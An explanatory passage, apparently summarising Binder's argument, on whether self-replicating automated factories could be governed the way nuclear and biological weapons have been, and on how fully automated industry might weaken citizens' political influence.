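Efforts to control weapons offer precedents for both success and failure. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Treaties, alliances, inspections and the difficulty of making enriched uranium and plutonium helped. Biological weapons were harder to control. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban and then ran a huge secret programme, which was easier to hide because germs can be grown from a tiny sample in ordinary-looking laboratories.

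People could control a self-replicating factory that needed rare parts in much the same way as they control nuclear weapons. A factory that could grow from a small seed and common rock would be harder to control, like biological weapons. Binder's argument is therefore much stronger for an industry that has reached full closure than for one that still depends on a few suppliers. The pressure to break an agreement would be greater than with either kind of weapon, because self-replicating factories could double their owner's wealth every year.

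Limits also require governments that want to keep them. Binder warns that a state with fully automated industry would no longer need its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers, so they would lose much of their influence over it. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in building such industry. Binder does not think this loss of influence is inevitable. The same machines could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation, and he expects the main obstacles to be political.
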